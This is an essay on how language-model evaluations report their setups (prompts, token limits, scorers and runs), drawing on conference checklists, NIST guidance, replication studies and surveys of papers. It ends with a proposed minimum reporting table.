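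Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark's published specification sets how much memory each task should get but not how to enforce the limit. Both systems followed it, but Anthropic's shut a task down as soon as it exceeded the limit, while the leaderboard's tolerated short peaks. When Anthropic varied only the computing resources, scores differed by 6 points between the strictest setup and one with no limit.

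Sometimes replicators can't obtain the original setup. Amatya and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce any of the five methods. For one, FLAME, they confirmed the improvement in factual accuracy but not the claim that it came without reducing helpfulness. The trained model's win rate against a comparison model was 37.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. But the judge model used for the original figure had been retired, and FLAME's developers had never released some of the models they used in training. The replicators used substitutes for both, so they can't tell whether the claim was false or the substitutes lowered the win rate.

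Replicators also make choices that affect results. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated a study of DExperts, a method that steers a model away from toxic words. They weakened the steering and added a repetition penalty because the text had come out repetitive. With these settings, 100% of the texts were safe on a test of open toxicity and 98.5% were safe on a test of subtler hate speech. They describe this difference as a gap in robustness, but they had also raised the length from 20 to 30 tokens for the second test. If the risk is the same at every token, cutting those texts to 20 tokens would raise the safe share only to 99.0%, so length probably explains only part of the gap. Running both tests at both lengths would have shown how much.

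## What to report, and what papers report now

A replicator may have to run dozens of setups because a paper left out its prompt, temperature and token limit. The original authors could have reported them in a few minutes. Two of the main research communities each make authors fill in a checklist that should prevent such gaps, but neither checklist mentions any of the three settings by name.

### The conference checklists

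The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Authors answer yes, no or N/A to each of 16 questions and justify every answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the paper.

Question 4 is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, to the extent that this affects the main claims. Answering no to a question generally isn't grounds for rejection, and the instructions include a sample justification, that error bars would have taken too much computing. But NeurIPS warns that a no to question 4 "will not be perceived well". A no to question 5, on releasing code and data, is acceptable unless the code is central to the contribution.

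Asking only about what "affects the main claims" leaves a gap. Often only an ablation can show which settings affect a claim, so authors who tried only one token limit can honestly answer yes without reporting it.

None of the 16 questions mentions the prompt given to a language model, the token limit or the scorer. The question about experimental settings gives data splits, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the type of optimizer as examples, which mostly concern training. Two other questions are more relevant. One asks for the version of any existing code, data or model, which should cover a judge or an embedding model. The other asks whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed attempts, and the answer gives some indication of how many setups the authors tried.

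A short paper can still report a lot. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested how well small models look up values in a table. They answered no to two of the 16 questions because they withheld their code until after review to stay anonymous and hadn't kept a full record of their computing time. Neither omission makes the results much harder to trust.

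More usefully, their appendix describes the prompt templates, the exact revision of each model, the answer-extraction rule and the 64-token limit. They also report that no reply in the main experiment was longer than 10 tokens, so the limit truncated none of them. They disclose that they replaced one planned model with another and discarded an experiment after noticing that its prompts effectively labelled every row.

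ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has a similar list called the Responsible NLP Research checklist. Three of its questions bear on evaluation setups:

- Authors should describe how they searched for good hyperparameters and report the results of the whole search, including attempts that didn't work. This would cover the number of prompts tried, if authors think of a prompt as a hyperparameter.
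- They should make clear whether a result is a single run, an average or the best of several.
- They should give the version and settings of any evaluation package, because two implementations of the same metric can give slightly different scores.

The list also omits prompts and token limits. It draws on a 2021 NeurIPS checklist and a 2019 reproducibility checklist, written when most researchers in the field trained their own models, which probably explains its vocabulary. Both current checklists include a question about providing the full text of the instructions given to human participants, but neither has a matching question about the instructions given to a model.

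ACL conferences also accept a "no" with a good reason. Papers that systematically give neither a reason nor a pointer to the relevant section can be rejected without review. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), papers with incorrect or misleading answers can be too. Since that conference, the completed checklists of accepted papers have been public, so anyone replicating the work can compare the answers with the paper. Both communities therefore require authors to answer the questions, but not to disclose every setting.

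NeurIPS (2026) gives its reviewers stricter guidelines for papers about evaluations and datasets. Reviewers have to consider whether another team could rerun a new benchmark from the paper alone. If the main contribution is a reusable tool, the authors have to release the code. Other authors must explain why if they withhold their code, and reviewers may reject the paper if they can't assess its claims without the code.

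The same guidelines give researchers a reason to run ablations. Showing that different evaluation assumptions lead to different conclusions counts as original work, and the guidelines include a category for replications and audits of existing evaluations. A researcher who finds that a popular benchmark's ranking depends on its token limit can publish that finding without inventing a new method.

### Evaluation cards and government guidance

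*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a standard summary card for each model. The card lists each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method, and developers should make the full prompts available. The sample card has no field for the token limit, the scorer's version, the number of runs or the test date, although developers could put these in the footnotes.

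| | Prompts | Token limit | Scorer version | Who has to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Not named | Not named | Only through a general question about existing code, data and models | Authors submitting to the conference |
| ACL checklist | Not named | Not named | Named, for existing packages | Authors submitting through ACL Rolling Review |
| EvalCards | Named | Not named | Not named, only the metric | Nobody |

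Government guidance on benchmark tests is voluntary too. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible, and NIST acknowledges that consistent practices are only starting to emerge. In reply, Princeton University researchers sent NIST their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

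In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best-practice document. It does not cover the design of new evaluations, the interpretation of results or most of the problems specific to testing agents. For agents, it refers readers to sources including NIST's draft and a protocol by METR. The omission on agents is significant because harnesses and token budgets matter so much, although many of the document's practices also apply to agents.

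None of these rules covers the report a company publishes with a new model, unless the company also submits it to a conference. Dhar and colleagues point out that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk. That requirement doesn't by itself give outside readers the prompts used in the tests.

### What social scientists report

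The best counts of reporting practice come from social science, where researchers use language models for measurement, such as labeling posts as offensive. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals for papers that prompted a model to measure a social concept. They found 27 papers, published between 2023 and 2025, containing 50 separate measurement tasks.

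| Detail reported | Papers (of 27) | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 26 | 48 |
| Prompt | 22 | 45 |
| Sampling settings | 11 | 26 |
| Treatment of refusals and other unusable answers | 10 | 21 |
| How the researchers extracted the answer | 4 | 6 |

The figure of 26 for the model overstates how often authors identified the exact model they used. For commercial models, they often gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which has referred to many different models.

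The figure of four for answer extraction is probably less serious than it looks, even though the extraction rule changed Verma's scores a lot. Many of the prompts told the model to answer only with a number, and a reply of "1" needs little extraction. But some models add a sentence anyway, and a reader can't tell how often that happened.

The treatment of refusals worries us more, because it can bias a result undetected. One paper in the review discarded posts that triggered the model's content filter. Another kept asking the model until it gave a number. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and the filter blocks 40 of these and 10 of the harmless ones. If the blocked posts are discarded, a model that labels every remaining post correctly will find 60 hateful posts among 950, or 6.3% instead of 10%. One of the 27 papers tested for this bias and found that removing refusals made no difference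 to its results, but this is weak evidence about other topics.

Desai and colleagues also looked at how authors chose their prompts. Some followed the guidelines written for human annotators, some borrowed a prompt from earlier work and some tested several prompts. In eight papers, the authors refined the prompt by informal trial and error against reference data such as human labels. If they then used the same data to validate the final prompt, the reported agreement is probably too high.

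Validation was also uneven. Six papers reported no validation for a total of eight tasks. In at least one case, the human labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts, far too few to measure errors in a rare category. If one post in 20 were hateful, a sample of 50 would contain two or three hateful posts.

The review covers all 27 papers in these journals that met the criteria, so the counts have no sampling error. The counts may not apply to other journals, where editors could be less demanding. The review has no separate count for token limits.

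### What model developers report

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the technical reports of 40 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), drawn at random from 64 eligible reports. Twenty-eight of the reports contained claims that some part of the model's architecture or training was new, 73 in total. For 19 of these claims, the developers ran a controlled comparison, training the model with and without the new part while keeping its size, data and number of training tokens the same. For another 20, they ran a comparison but changed other things too, and for the remaining 34 they reported no comparison.

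These ablations test model design, not prompts, and the study doesn't count how many developers varied the wording of a question or the token limit. Its finding that only four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one run or gave a spread across runs also concerns training runs, which can cost millions of dollars. Rerunning a benchmark on a finished model costs far less, so a developer who trained a model once may well have tested it ten times.

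Eight of the 40 developers reran rival models under the same setup as their own, as Mistral AI did for Mistral 7B with its own testing code. Twenty-two copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, so differences in setup could account for part of the gap between those scores and their own.

Copying a score is fairly safe on GPQA-Diamond, where Epoch AI's reruns matched the published figures, but much riskier on tests of agents.

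Language models coded the reports, which is an unusual weakness of the study. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report, and Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation they relied on appears in the report, but no human has checked whether the models interpreted the reports correctly. Grok's decisions account for seven of the 19 controlled comparisons. The sample also leaves out models with no linked paper, whose documentation is probably worse.

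Türkoğlu stresses that an untested claim may still be true, and asks developers who didn't make a comparison or do a second run to say so. This takes no computing, and evaluators could do the same by writing "we tried one prompt". But those who admit this look worse than competitors who say nothing. Türkoğlu accepts that disadvantage, but most authors probably won't unless editors require everyone to make the same admission.

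Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in their card for three models from public documents. They couldn't establish the metric for any of 13 benchmarks for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or for six of 11 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Some of these gaps are harmless, because a score of 62.1 on GPQA-Diamond is almost certainly accuracy, but the metric for a speech translation test isn't obvious.

They also couldn't tell whether many of the prompts included solved examples. They put these scores in a column headed "Alternative Prompting", where a reader could easily take "unknown" to mean "with examples". A reporting form therefore needs a separate entry for "not stated". The case studies cover only three models, all from 2025 or earlier, so current reports may be better or worse.

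### One standard setup or several

Even if every paper reported its setup in full, people would still disagree about which setups evaluators should use. Some want everyone to use the same setup, so that a difference between two scores reflects the models. Others want each evaluator to run several setups, so that readers can see how much a conclusion depends on the choice.

Türkoğlu makes the case for a single setup, comparing it to measuring every model with the same yardstick. A single setup also leaves evaluators less room to pick a flattering prompt, and an outsider can check the result with one rerun.

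Comparable scores can still mislead. In the invented comparison of models A and B, A would rank first under a standard limit of 4,000 tokens, and B would rank first under a limit of 32,000. Laboratories that all used the same limit would agree on the ranking because they followed the same instructions, but their agreement would not show that the ranking holds for users with other settings.

Ma and colleagues provide a real example. They wrote the same tables into the prompt in two ways, either row by row or column by column with the heading next to its values, and asked models to look up a value. In an experiment with 16 table shapes, the two formats looked almost equally good on average, but they did well on opposite shapes:

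| Tables | Row by row | Column by column |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 shapes | 34.0% | 36.4% |
| 4 rows, 32 columns | 8.0% | 58.0% |
| 32 rows, 4 columns | 52.0% | 21.3% |

The models' difficulty with a table comes from the combination of its shape and its format. An evaluator who used only a standard format would wrongly conclude that models struggle with wide tables if that format were row by row, or with tall tables if it were column by column. The tables were artificial and the three models in the study were small, so larger models may do better with both formats. The example still shows that a standard format can make an effect of the prompt look like a property of the task.

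NIST is pursuing both approaches. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a testing programme that started in July 2026, in which NIST keeps the test data hidden until the test. The programme initially covers models that process images as well as text. A month later, NIST published a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The two approaches are reasonably compatible, because a government comparing suppliers needs a common test, while a hospital choosing a model for its own records needs one that resembles its own work.

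Each extra setup adds to the cost of an evaluation. Testing models A and B takes 1,000 replies in one setup and 8,000 in all eight. With agents, this can quickly become unaffordable. AISI's longer hacking tests cost about $10 a run. At that price, 100 tasks cost $1,000 per model in one setup and $8,000 in eight.

Testing several setups often takes less compute than it seems, though. Scoring the 32,000-token replies at both limits would halve the number of replies to 4,000, and evaluators can run a small pilot to find out which settings are worth varying. An evaluator who can run only one setup can still report it fully and limit the claim to that setup.

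It also helps to say why a setting stayed fixed. Davey and colleagues used one temperature and one token limit in their study of repetitive output. They justify this with an earlier finding that, even with sampling designed for variety, 81% of pairs of replies from the same model had a similarity above 0.7. Other settings might therefore reduce the repetition but were unlikely to remove it.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies expressing different ideas are often that similar too. But readers can notice the weakness only because Davey and colleagues explained their choice.

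A company can update or retire a closed model that people use through its servers. A standard setup keeps the prompt constant but not the model, so scores from March and November may come from different models with the same name. If an evaluator tests several setups, the model might change partway through, and the evaluator would mistake that change for an effect of the prompt.

Evaluators should use a dated model version where the company offers one. They can also run the setups in random order within a few days, then repeat the first one at the end. If its two scores differ by more than chance would explain, the model or the service has probably changed. Saving the replies also helps, because other people can apply a new scorer to them even after the model is retired and can no longer be prompted. NeurIPS accepts that access to closed models may be limited but still expects other researchers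 to have some way to verify the results, and saved replies are the easiest to provide.

Standards also go out of date. A limit of 2,000 tokens was generous for models that answered directly, but it cuts off most of a reasoning model's work. When a benchmark's organisers raise the limit, old and new scores stop being comparable. The organisers can run a few models under both limits and publish both sets of scores, so that readers can see how much of any increase came from the new limit.

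Publishing every test question and reply lets developers train future models on them, deliberately or by accident. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then only the organisers can vary the setup, so an outsider who suspects that the token limit decided the ranking cannot check.

Organisers who keep their questions hidden can still publish much more than an overall score. They can publish the prompt template, which contains everything except the question, and each model's mark on every question, so that readers can compare two models question by question. They can also run several setups and publish all the results. Outsiders can run their own ablations on a set of public examples, as they can with the public games of ARC-AGI-3, though the results may not carry over if the hidden questions are harder. Models often restate the question in their replies, so the organisers may have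 to show the replies only to auditors.

Developers can tune their models to a published standard prompt even when the questions are secret. Organisers who suspect this can also test the models with a few unpublished wordings of the prompt and see whether the scores drop.

We think evaluators should run one widely used setup, so that others can compare scores, and add more setups whenever the conclusion is meant to hold beyond that setup. They should decide which result is the main one before running anything. The standard setup with a clear label is enough for a leaderboard, but a paper that concludes that one model reasons better than another needs more setups.

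### A minimum reporting table

The table lists the minimum an evaluator should report. The right-hand column gives an invented example for models A and B and their 500 questions.

| What to report | Entry for the two-model example |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | The appendix has the full text of all four templates. No system message and no solved examples. |
| How the evaluator chose the variants | Prompt 1 is the benchmark's own. A script drew the others at random from 60 requests written by users, and two people checked that they set the same task. |
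| Number tried | Six prompts and two token limits. After a pilot on 50 other questions, the evaluator dropped two prompts because the extraction rule missed many correct answers. The results file has their pilot scores. |
| Token limit and truncation rate | At 4,000 tokens: 6% for A and 22% for B. At 32,000 tokens: 0.4% for A and 1% for B. Cut-off replies count as wrong. |
| Scorer and embedding model, with versions | A regular expression, version 1.2 of the released code. Unreadable answers count as wrong. No judge or embedding model. |
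| Runs and sampling settings | One run of each setup, at temperature 1 and default reasoning effort. |
| Model identifier and date | model-a-2026-09-01 and model-b-2026-10-15, through each developer's own interface, 9 to 12 November 2026. |
| Full results | All 16 scores are in the paper. A public file has the question number, reply, length, reason for stopping and mark for each of the 8,000 replies. |

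B gained 15 points from the higher limit, perhaps only because it could finish more of its replies, as its truncation rate fell by 21 points. The results file would show how many of its newly correct answers were to questions on which the lower limit had cut it off. If nearly all were, the extra room to finish explains the gain. If many were to questions B had already finished and got wrong, the explanation is more likely to be chance or a change in how B reasons when it has more room.

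Authors are most likely to leave out the number of prompts they tried, because it includes prompts that don't appear in the paper. Without that number, a reader can't tell four planned prompts from the best four of 40. The reason for dropping a prompt matters too. An extraction rule that misses correct answers is a good reason if the evaluator checked it by reading the replies, but a low score is not.

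An evaluation that uses embeddings needs a longer entry for the scorer. For the story test, it might read: "text-embedding-3-small, no instruction, whole stories up to 400 tokens, average cosine similarity between stories on the same subject; repeated with BGE-M3." The evaluator should also report how many stories ended before 400 tokens. If a judge model does the scoring, the entry should include the model's dated version and full prompt.

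For agents, the evaluator should also name the harness and its version, list the tools, and state whether the token budget includes input tokens. In the entry for runs, the evaluator should state whether a task counts as solved if only one of several attempts succeeds.

Some evaluators won't be able to fill in every row, for example because they lost the logs or a contract forbids them to publish a prompt. They should write "not recorded" or "withheld" and give the reason, as Ma and colleagues did for their computing time. A blank could mean that the evaluator used a default, forgot to write the setting down or preferred not to mention it. Lack of space doesn't justify leaving rows out, since NeurIPS sets no page limit on technical appendices.
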